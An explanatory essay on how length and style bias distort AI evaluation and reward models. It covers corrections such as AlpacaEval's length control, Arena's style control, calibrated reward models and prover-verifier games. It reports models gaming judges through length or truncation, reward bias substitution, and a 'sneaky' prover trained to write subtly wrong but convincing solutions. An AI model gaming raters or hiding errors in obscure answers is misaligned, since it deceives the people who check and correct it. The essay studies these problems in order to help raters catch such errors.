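Suppose φ is 1 and a model is exactly as good as the baseline on some instruction, so that a and c × γ are both zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the regression predicts that it will win 68% of the time. Without the length term, the regression predicts 50%.

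The regression estimates φ by comparing results across instructions. φ is positive if a model wins more often when its answer is much longer than the baseline's than when it is only slightly longer. But the judge's choices don't show why the longer answers won. Suppose a model wins 50% of the time on the half of the instructions where its answers are as long as the baseline's, and 70% of the time on the half where they are longer, for a raw win rate of 60%. Leaving aside the instruction term, the regression can fit these results perfectly by attributing the whole difference to length, which gives a controlled win rate of 50%.

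The 50% figure is right if the extra text was padding that the judge overrated. But if the model wrote more on the questions where it had more useful information to give, the correction takes away an advantage it deserved. The regression gives 50% in both cases because the answer lengths and the judge's choices are the same. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

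### Tests of the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a model could raise its score by writing more. They asked models to be either as detailed or as concise as possible. The table shows the win rates of four models from 2023 under each instruction.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
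| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and well for GPT-4 Turbo, whose range of scores narrowed from 41 points to 10. It did less for the other two models. Before the correction, switching Claude 2.1 from concise to detailed answers added 15 points and more than doubled its score. Afterward, the switch still added 12 points, though this no longer doubled the score. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

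Correcting for length also changed the ranking. GPT-4 (June 2023), which wrote short answers, rose 20 places. Open-source models trained on preferences tended to fall, which fits the suspicion that some had benefited from the judge's length bias.

The new ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though a difference of that size could still be chance (p = 0.07). Agreement improved even though Chatbot Arena's ranking didn't correct for length at the time. The most likely reason is that the AI judge favoured length more than people did, as Saito and colleagues found with an earlier version of GPT-4. Removing the whole effect of length may then have matched people's votes better than leaving it all in.

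Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own measure. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriate for a model whose answers are mostly cut to almost nothing, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. The truncated answers lost and those about as long as the baseline's won, so the regression predicted that the model would win often if all its answers were as long as the baseline's.

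To limit this, the researchers added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first, and to length only for what is left. This reduced the cheating model's score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure, and barely changed the scores of ordinary models.

The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. A length-balanced win rate averages a model's results separately for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, then weights the two averages equally. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

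| Measure | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, standard and detailed answers | Points gained by cutting answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

A model can easily cheat the length-balanced measure by putting only a few answers, its best ones, in one of the two groups. None of these tests measures whether the judge preferred correct answers.

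### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction for human votes in August 2024. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* explains, the site's ranking gives each model a Bradley-Terry score, and style control adds terms for the differences in length, headings, lists and bold type between the two answers. The length term starts from

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

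This makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then rescales each feature so that the coefficients can be compared. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a coefficient of 0.249 for length means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins with probability

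1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)) = 56.2%.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one standard deviation more | Coefficient without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

A model that would win 40% of the time at equal length would win 46% with an answer one standard deviation longer. This effect is moderate, but it was enough to reorder the leaderboard because many models had similar scores. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini down from 6th to 18th, GPT-4o-mini down from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th.

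The last column of the table shows that the coefficients depend on what else is in the regression. Lists seem to matter more than three times as much when length is left out, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. Usefulness may be another missing term. If longer answers tend to be more useful, some of the 0.249 reflects a preference for usefulness. LMSYS gives the example of reasoning questions, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. It calls its analysis observational for this reason, and planned randomised trials.

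A model's rank also depends on which features someone decides to count as style. Claude 3 Opus came 14th with only length controlled, 8th with only formatting controlled and 10th with both. Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes the site's later tests of controls for emojis and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, apparently because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When a user has asked for a harsh tone, a correction that treats it as style removes part of what made the answer good. The same problem arises with length whenever someone asks for a thorough explanation.

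### How the rankings use these controls now

In 2026, the site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its web development, image and video rankings have only one version. The public code behind the rankings, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, handles style much as it did in 2024, by adding terms to a Bradley-Terry regression.

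Arena doesn't treat the correction as equally valid everywhere. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it made the uncorrected search ranking the default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary conversations that the site had turned into comparisons between two models. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

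Correcting for position is much easier to defend than correcting for length. Being on the left can't make an answer more useful, so any advantage from it is an error. An extra paragraph may be useful or useless, but the regression subtracts the average effect of length either way.

Showdown, a ranking from the data company Scale AI, uses a similar method. It occasionally interrupts people's ordinary chats and asks them to compare the next answer with one from another model. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that the answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These raw figures also reflect any differences in quality between the models.

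Showdown controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load. The table shows how the ranks of six models changed in September 2025. Models whose scores are too close to separate can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Loading time only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
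| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks anywhere from third to tenth, depending on the controls. Controlling for loading time can also remove real differences in quality. People preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason before answering are slower, and Scale AI found that the thinking versions of Claude did better on harder questions, so part of the preference for slow answers may be a preference for better ones. When the regression subtracts the effect of loading time, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 falls from second to seventh.

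### Comparing answers of equal length

Instead of estimating what would happen at equal length, researchers can compare answers that really are about equally long. Hu and colleagues did this after splitting the quality of an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the chance that the judge accepts the answer. It doesn't depend on length, and it covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it with conditional entropy, which tends to rise as answers get longer. In their view, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

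Their experiments held one part roughly constant while changing the other. When they asked GPT-4 for answers that were biased, illogical or full of broad, unrelated detail, the answers had about as much information mass as its ordinary ones but lost to them. When they asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers, those beat its ordinary ones 70% of the time.

This split helps explain why padding and useful detail can have different effects. But it defines desirability by what the judge accepts, so it can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one whose mistake the judge misses.

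Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers for the length-matched comparison, the first with answers of up to 200 words, the next with 200 to 400, and so on up to 1,000. They compared each test answer with a reference answer in the same length range. They also had 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry vote on the answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4 under three instructions.

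| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, standard reference | AI judge, standard reference | AI judge, length-controlled | People, length-matched reference | AI judge, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

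The length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. It is therefore fairer to compare it with people's votes on the length-matched pairs than with their votes on the standard comparison, where the answers differ in length. The controlled rate differs from the length-matched votes by about 6, 2 and 10 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that it is unreliable because it differs from the standard votes by 7 to 24 points.

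The 10-point error matters most here, because people still preferred the answers written to be detailed, relevant and logical when the reference was about as long, yet the controlled rate puts them no higher than the baseline's. The correction seems to have removed some real quality along with the effect of length. Part of the error may come from the matched references, since GPT-4 had to write them to a word limit, which could have made them worse.

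Length matching also shows how much of a model's improvement depends on length. Hu and colleagues compared TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization, which had made their answers longer. The largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 points against the standard reference and by 7.0 points against references of matched length. The smallest model's rose by 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement remained at equal length, although longer answers had made it look larger.

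### Which length should the answers have?

Even a perfect estimate at equal length depends on the length chosen. A rater might prefer one model's answers at 100 words and another's at 500. AlpacaEval uses the length of the baseline's answers, which average about 360 words.

Researchers at Meta and New York University argue in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) that many questions have no single right answer length. Someone asking about the tennis player Coco Gauff might want a few sentences or several pages, depending on where and why they are asking. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on the limit. With the best limit, this small model scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a much stronger entry on the leaderboard.

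Hu and colleagues found larger changes with GPT-4. Its length-controlled win rate was 44% when they asked for up to 200 words, rose to 54% at 600 to 800 words, and fell to 36% at 800 to 1,000. The raw win rate rose from 21% to 71%, then fell to 67%. Length control removed most of the rise but made the final drop larger.

These changes show that a developer can still raise a length-controlled score by choosing the right length. They don't prove that the correction failed, because a word limit also changes what a model includes, and an answer with room for a worked example may deserve to win more often.

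The Meta and New York University researchers propose putting a length limit in the instruction instead. In their version of AlpacaEval, each question has a word limit equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and an AI judge compares the rest with the baseline. This stops models from winning by writing more, and it reflects how people often use chatbots, with a particular amount of space or time in mind.

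The resulting score, however, clearly depends as much on whether a model obeys the length limit as on the quality of its answers. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of its comparisons, while Llama 3 70B broke it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. Counting only answers within the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%. GPT-4 Turbo may have kept to the limit mainly on easier questions, which could have raised its win rate on those answers.

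### Equal win rates with unequal numbers of missed errors

Preference at equal length, whether estimated or measured directly, doesn't show which errors the judges noticed. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong. All their answers are as long as the baseline's, so there is no length effect to remove. Judges catch 70% of the first model's errors and 40% of the second's. They always pick the baseline's answer when they notice an error, and otherwise treat the model's answer as correct.

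| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 200 |
| Errors caught (detection rate) | 140 (70%) | 80 (40%) |
| Errors that pass (false approval rate) | 60 (30%) | 120 (60%) |
| Win rate when the rater notices no error | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 50% | 50% |
| Win rate if raters caught every error | 46.5% | 43.5% |

Both models have a controlled win rate of 50%, but raters miss twice as many of Model B's errors. Model A loses more comparisons because of errors that raters catch, but its win rate is the same because raters like its other answers slightly more. If raters caught every error, Model A would have the higher win rate.

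Model B's errors might be harder to find because its answers are denser. Two answers of 200 words count as equally long even if one makes 4 checkable claims and the other makes 20, so a control for length can't correct for density. Such a control might encourage density, because a developer who can't gain by adding words can still pack more claims into the same number of words. Controls for headings, lists and bold type don't correct for density either.

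Agreement with human votes wouldn't reveal the problem. If people and an AI judge overlook the same 120 errors, they will agree about Model B, and the judge's ranking could match the human ranking perfectly. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a silver standard because its users may respond to surface features more than to factual accuracy. A correlation of 0.98 shows that AlpacaEval can predict how those users would rank models, even if they miss factual errors.

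Researchers could learn more about obfuscation from the same regression by using questions with known answers. They could then estimate separate length coefficients for right and wrong answers, since length that hides errors should mainly help the wrong ones. They would also need to ask raters whether each answer was correct, because a preference alone doesn't show that a rater missed an error.

Arena has begun to measure some failures using more than votes. Since June 2026, its ranking of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, has used signs such as how often people retry a request or express disapproval. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

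Like votes, signs of disapproval miss errors that users don't notice. Arena also counts how often an agent's commands fail, a measure that depends less on the user. Since October, an AI judge has examined the purpose and result of each command, replacing simple rules that missed some failures because the agent had chained several commands together, which hid the error. A failed command often leaves evidence in the session record, but finding a false claim in a chat answer may require someone to know the subject or look it up.

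## Can training and review be changed so that obscurity is not rewarded?

Controlling for length in a ranking changes a finished model's score but not how the model writes. To change how models write, developers can stop reward models from rewarding length, or make errors easier to find so that a model gains less reward from hiding them in obscure answers. These remedies work against obfuscation only if they help people catch more wrong answers, which the researchers who propose them have mostly not measured.

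### Taking length out of the reward

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from an answer's reward score for every word or character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried a penalty of 0.001 points per character as a comparison for their own method. An answer 1,000 characters longer than its rival therefore had to score more than one point higher before the penalty to win. A fixed penalty is the same size whether the reward model favours length strongly or hardly at all.

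Their own method estimates each reward model's preference from scores it has already given. Suppose a reward model gives 5.0 to an answer of 1,500 characters and 4.6 to one of 500. Among thousands of other answers, those of about 1,500 characters average 4.2 and those of about 500 average 3.5. The long answer is 0.8 above the average for its length and the short one is 1.1 above, so the short one wins after calibration. In symbols,

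calibrated score = r(x) − r̂(length of x),

where r(x) is the original score and r̂ is a smooth curve through the scores of answers of similar length. Nobody has to retrain anything, and calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on a single processor.

Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Calibration raised the models' scores by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fixed penalty. The largest gain was 9.2 points, and the largest loss was 1.0. But calibration assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, so, like a length-controlled win rate, it can remove an advantage that longer answers deserve.

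Other methods correct the reward model while developers train it. ODIN, from 2024, splits the reward model's output into two scores, one for length and one for quality, so that developers can train on quality alone. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, object that ODIN, like a fixed penalty, assumes that scores rise in a straight line with length. Their method learns the shape of the relationship:

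1. Train an ordinary reward model on raters' choices, along with whatever length bias it picks up.
2. Train a second, much smaller model that sees only an answer's length. Adjust it until its predictions correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores.
3. Train the reward model further, minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + |ρ|, where ρ is the correlation between its scores and the small model's predictions. The first term keeps it in line with raters' choices, and the second discourages scores that length alone could predict.
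4. Alternate between training the two models every eight steps, so that the small model can pick up any length bias that remains.

The small model's curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with raters' choices in new pairs. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 58% of these pairs.

| Reward model | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer | All pairs |
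|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, uncorrected | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

When raters had chosen the shorter answer, the uncorrected Gemma model agreed with them slightly less than half the time. The fitted curve removed most of the imbalance and hardly changed overall agreement. Zhao and colleagues also used the Qwen reward models to label pairs for direct preference optimization. Using labels from the corrected model instead of the uncorrected one shortened the trained model's answers from 254 tokens to 174 and raised its length-controlled win rate from 58.6% to 62.2%.

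Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that removing all correlation with length may go too far, since people sometimes want a long answer. Another method from 2025, ALBM by Bu and colleagues, therefore adjusts the reward to suit the prompt.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, change the training pairs instead. When a reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a short one, B, they rewrite A at B's length without changing its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, it had probably preferred A for its length. When more than half of such rewrites reverse the preference, they train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also write versions of an answer that are equally long but have worse content, such as missing details or altered facts, and train the reward model to prefer the original. They report less length bias and more concise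 answers.

The equal-length pairs come closest to teaching a reward model to detect errors, because the model can't use length to choose between the answers. But a better reward model doesn't help raters see errors. If raters preferred a long wrong answer because they missed its mistake, Zhao and colleagues' method still trains the reward model to match that choice. The correction only makes the model less likely to learn that long answers are better in general.

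Shorter answers might still help people catch errors. Researchers could test this by training one model with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then asking people to judge whether each model's answers are correct. The published results for these corrections report win rates and answer lengths, not how well people catch errors.

### When a correction moves the problem elsewhere

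A model that can no longer score well by writing more may find another way. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In the experiment mentioned earlier, where a length penalty made answers overconfident, they trained a small Llama model with a reward of

r(x) − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

setting λ to 0, 4 or 8 and running each version four times.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
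|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer was stated more confidently than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Right answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty left the model's confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The shorter answers may also have been harder to judge, since hedging would be a less reliable warning to readers who look for it.

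A length penalty might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. But the penalty had no statistically significant effect on flattery in the training experiment, which used one small model and one reward model.

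Developers can easily miss such side effects because they usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training uses answers that the language model writes itself. Suppose a reward model gives one point for length and one for a confident tone, and the language model hedges in its long answers but sounds confident in its short ones. Both kinds earn one point, so training favours neither. If developers then remove the point for length, only the short, confident answers earn a point, so they become more common.

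Model Y, by contrast, sounds confident in half of its answers, whatever their length. A confident tone adds one point to its reward both before and after the correction, so the correction doesn't affect its tone. The reward model gets the same test score whether developers use it to train X or Y, but the correction makes only X sound more confident.

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or makes answers worse, even if the testers know how good every answer is. Developers can distinguish them by training a model with each reward, or using each reward to pick the best of many answers, and comparing the results for quality and for other features such as confidence and flattery. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none was published with enough results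 to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

They also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. Across answers to many different instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after calibration, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after calibration. When one of the models picked the best of several solutions, calibration lowered its accuracy by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues likewise concluded that corrections can overshoot.

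One response is to correct several biases at once. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edit only the last step of a reward model, which multiplies its internal representation of an answer, h, by a list of weights, w, to produce a score. They find a direction, C, in h that varies with a feature such as length, confidence or flattery, then change the weights to

w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

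If λ is 1, the score no longer changes along that direction. For each new set of answers, the method finds the features that most affect the scores and corrects up to four of them.

The researchers built one of their tests from Arena votes in which style favored one answer and the voter preferred the other. Before the edit, five reward models agreed with the voters 32.8% of the time on average. After it, they agreed 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, though the best model reached 69.6%. The test measures how often reward models follow style when voters didn't, but it counts their choice as correct, so it can't show what happens when style misled the voters too.

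Editing the reward model also changed the models trained with it. Training with the original reward model lengthened Qwen3-4B's answers from an average of 274 words to 331, but with the edited one they averaged only 285. An AI judge rated the shorter answers slightly better (4.5 out of 10, compared with 4.3) and less flattering. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of check, which tests a trained model for flattery as well as length. But the judge didn't rate confidence, which rose in their experiment, and no person checked the answers for errors.

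### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

Training can also reward answers for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this with school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it began to solve each problem in several ways. They later became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. Training can therefore make answers harder to check even when it does not reward the model for a rater's approval.

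The researchers then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller verifier. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. The prover has two roles, which its instructions set. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns them for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing. If V is the verifier's score minus the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, the reward is

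- V, if V is positive and the solution suits the role,
- −V, if V is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role,
- −1, if V is zero or negative.

After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on examples that include the latest tricks. In theory, this ends with a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution from any prover, but in practice the researchers looked for gradual progress towards that.

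In the main test with people, 75 participants judged solutions by the helpful prover, half of which were right. The researchers excluded four participants who did no better than chance, which left almost 16,000 judgments. Participants' accuracy and speed improved over the rounds. By the end, they judged the prover's solutions about as accurately as those it wrote before this training, and more accurately than those of the model trained only to be right.

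This is the best evidence that training can protect people's ability to check answers, but it doesn't show that people caught more wrong solutions. The reported accuracy averages the share of wrong solutions that people rejected (the detection rate) and the share of right ones that they approved. A rise from 70% to 80% could mean that the detection rate rose from 60% to 80% while approval of right solutions stayed at 80%, or that the detection rate stayed at 60% while approval rose from 80% to 100%. Greater leniency alone would hardly change the average, so people probably did get better at telling right from wrong.

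The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In an example from a late round, it divided 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of the solution follows logically from that number and ends with four gallons instead of three. In a small pilot study, people caught fewer of the sneaky solutions from later rounds. But the ten participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may explain part of the decline.

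Results were similar for verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, the prover produced nonsense. One solution to a question about a man's age repeated stock phrases about "useful concepts" and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. A checker that is too weak can thus reward padding, and hurried raters may pose the same risk.

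The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as ordinary training rewards a high score from a reward model. They updated the verifier after each round, and it generally became harder to fool. However, people in the pilot study didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. Rewarding clarity may therefore require knowing which solutions are right. That limits the method, because raters matter most on questions developers can't already answer.

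Training for clarity also lowered accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the final prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting one model solve a problem in whatever way works best and having a second write a clear explanation. Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They trained a solver only to be right, then trained a translator to keep the solver's final answer but rewrite its solution as a proof that a verifier could check.

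| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Separating the two jobs almost eliminated the drawback. However, the ordinary prover could not work on the problem before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may account for part of the gap.

The translated proofs generally became shorter and better organised, but Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. The translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was 43% of the time here. The method would raise the detection rate only if people could spot the errors in those wrong proofs more easily after translation than in the solver's own work. A clear layout could expose a mistake, or it could make a wrong answer look carefully checked.

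### Penalise the writer or help the reader?

*Curbing Obfuscation* (Gu and Wenzel, 2020) compares similar remedies for markets. In its model, two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how hard its price is to understand. Buyers never buy at a price they don't understand, so a firm with an obscure price loses customers. It may still gain, because its rival then has more captive customers and less reason to cut its price, so both firms can charge more. In the main equilibrium, one firm makes its price perfectly clear and the other makes its price obscure.

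A government can make obfuscation more expensive for firms, for instance by banning the easiest tricks, or it can help consumers understand prices. In the simplest version of the model, an amount of obfuscation k confuses a share αk of buyers and costs the firm βk. The obscure firm then chooses

k = (α − β) / (2α²),

which confuses a share (α − β) / (2α) of buyers. Helping consumers lowers α, and regulating firms raises β. The table shows an example in which the product is worth 1 to each buyer.

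| | No policy (α = 4, β = 1) | Help consumers (α = 3, β = 1) | Regulate firms (α = 4, β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (k) | 0.094 | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| Buyers confused by the obscure price | 37.5% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Consumers' gain | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Total gain, including firms' profits | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The two policies aren't equally strong, so the table can't show which is better. It does show that firms obfuscate more when consumers get help, which undoes part of the benefit. If obfuscation were free for firms (β = 0), half of buyers would be confused however much help they got. A chatbot faces almost no penalty for extra words unless its developers add one, so the β = 0 case may be the most relevant to AI answers.

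Length penalties and corrected reward models resemble regulation of firms, because they discourage the model from writing complex answers. Rewarding a prover for solutions that a verifier can check has the same effect. Giving raters more time, better tools or links to sources resembles helping consumers. The evidence for helping raters is more direct, since people approved fewer wrong answers to difficult factual questions when a bare answer came with sources. Presenting arguments both for and against an answer may also help, though the evidence is weaker.

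In Gu and Wenzel's model, regulating firms never increases obfuscation or harms consumers, although it can lower the total gain if firms spend more on the obfuscation that remains. But firms in the model have only one way to obfuscate, while real sellers have several. When Pricewatch capped shipping fees, one retailer made customers wait for cheap delivery. Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty similarly led to unwarranted confidence. A penalty can also remove useful text, such as the steps a reader needs to check an answer.

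Helping consumers can backfire if it makes them less careful. In the model, they end up worse off if the help makes further obfuscation so much more effective that the harm from what firms add outweighs the benefit. Gu and Wenzel point to Mexico's private pension system, where the government published a single index of each fund's fees. Savers relied on the index, and funds raised the fees that had the least weight in it. An AI tool that flags errors could have the same effect if raters stop checking whatever it doesn't flag, because training would then favour the errors it misses. Gu and Wenzel know of no systematic evidence on how often such policies backfire in consumer finance.

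Buyers in this model walk away when confused, whereas a rater who approves by default accepts answers they can't follow. Helping such a rater can still prompt more complexity. The rater in the earlier example approves every obscure answer because 80% are correct and the rater's impressions are right only 60% of the time. If a new tool raises that 60% to 65%, an answer that looks wrong has a 68% chance of being correct, just below the rater's 70% threshold. The rater then starts rejecting answers that look wrong, which catches 65% of the wrong answers instead of none but also rejects 35% of the correct ones.

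If slightly more obscure writing pushed the rater's accuracy back below 63%, the rater would approve everything again. Training that rewards approval would then reinforce that writing unless the penalty for the added obscurity exceeded the reward for the extra approvals.
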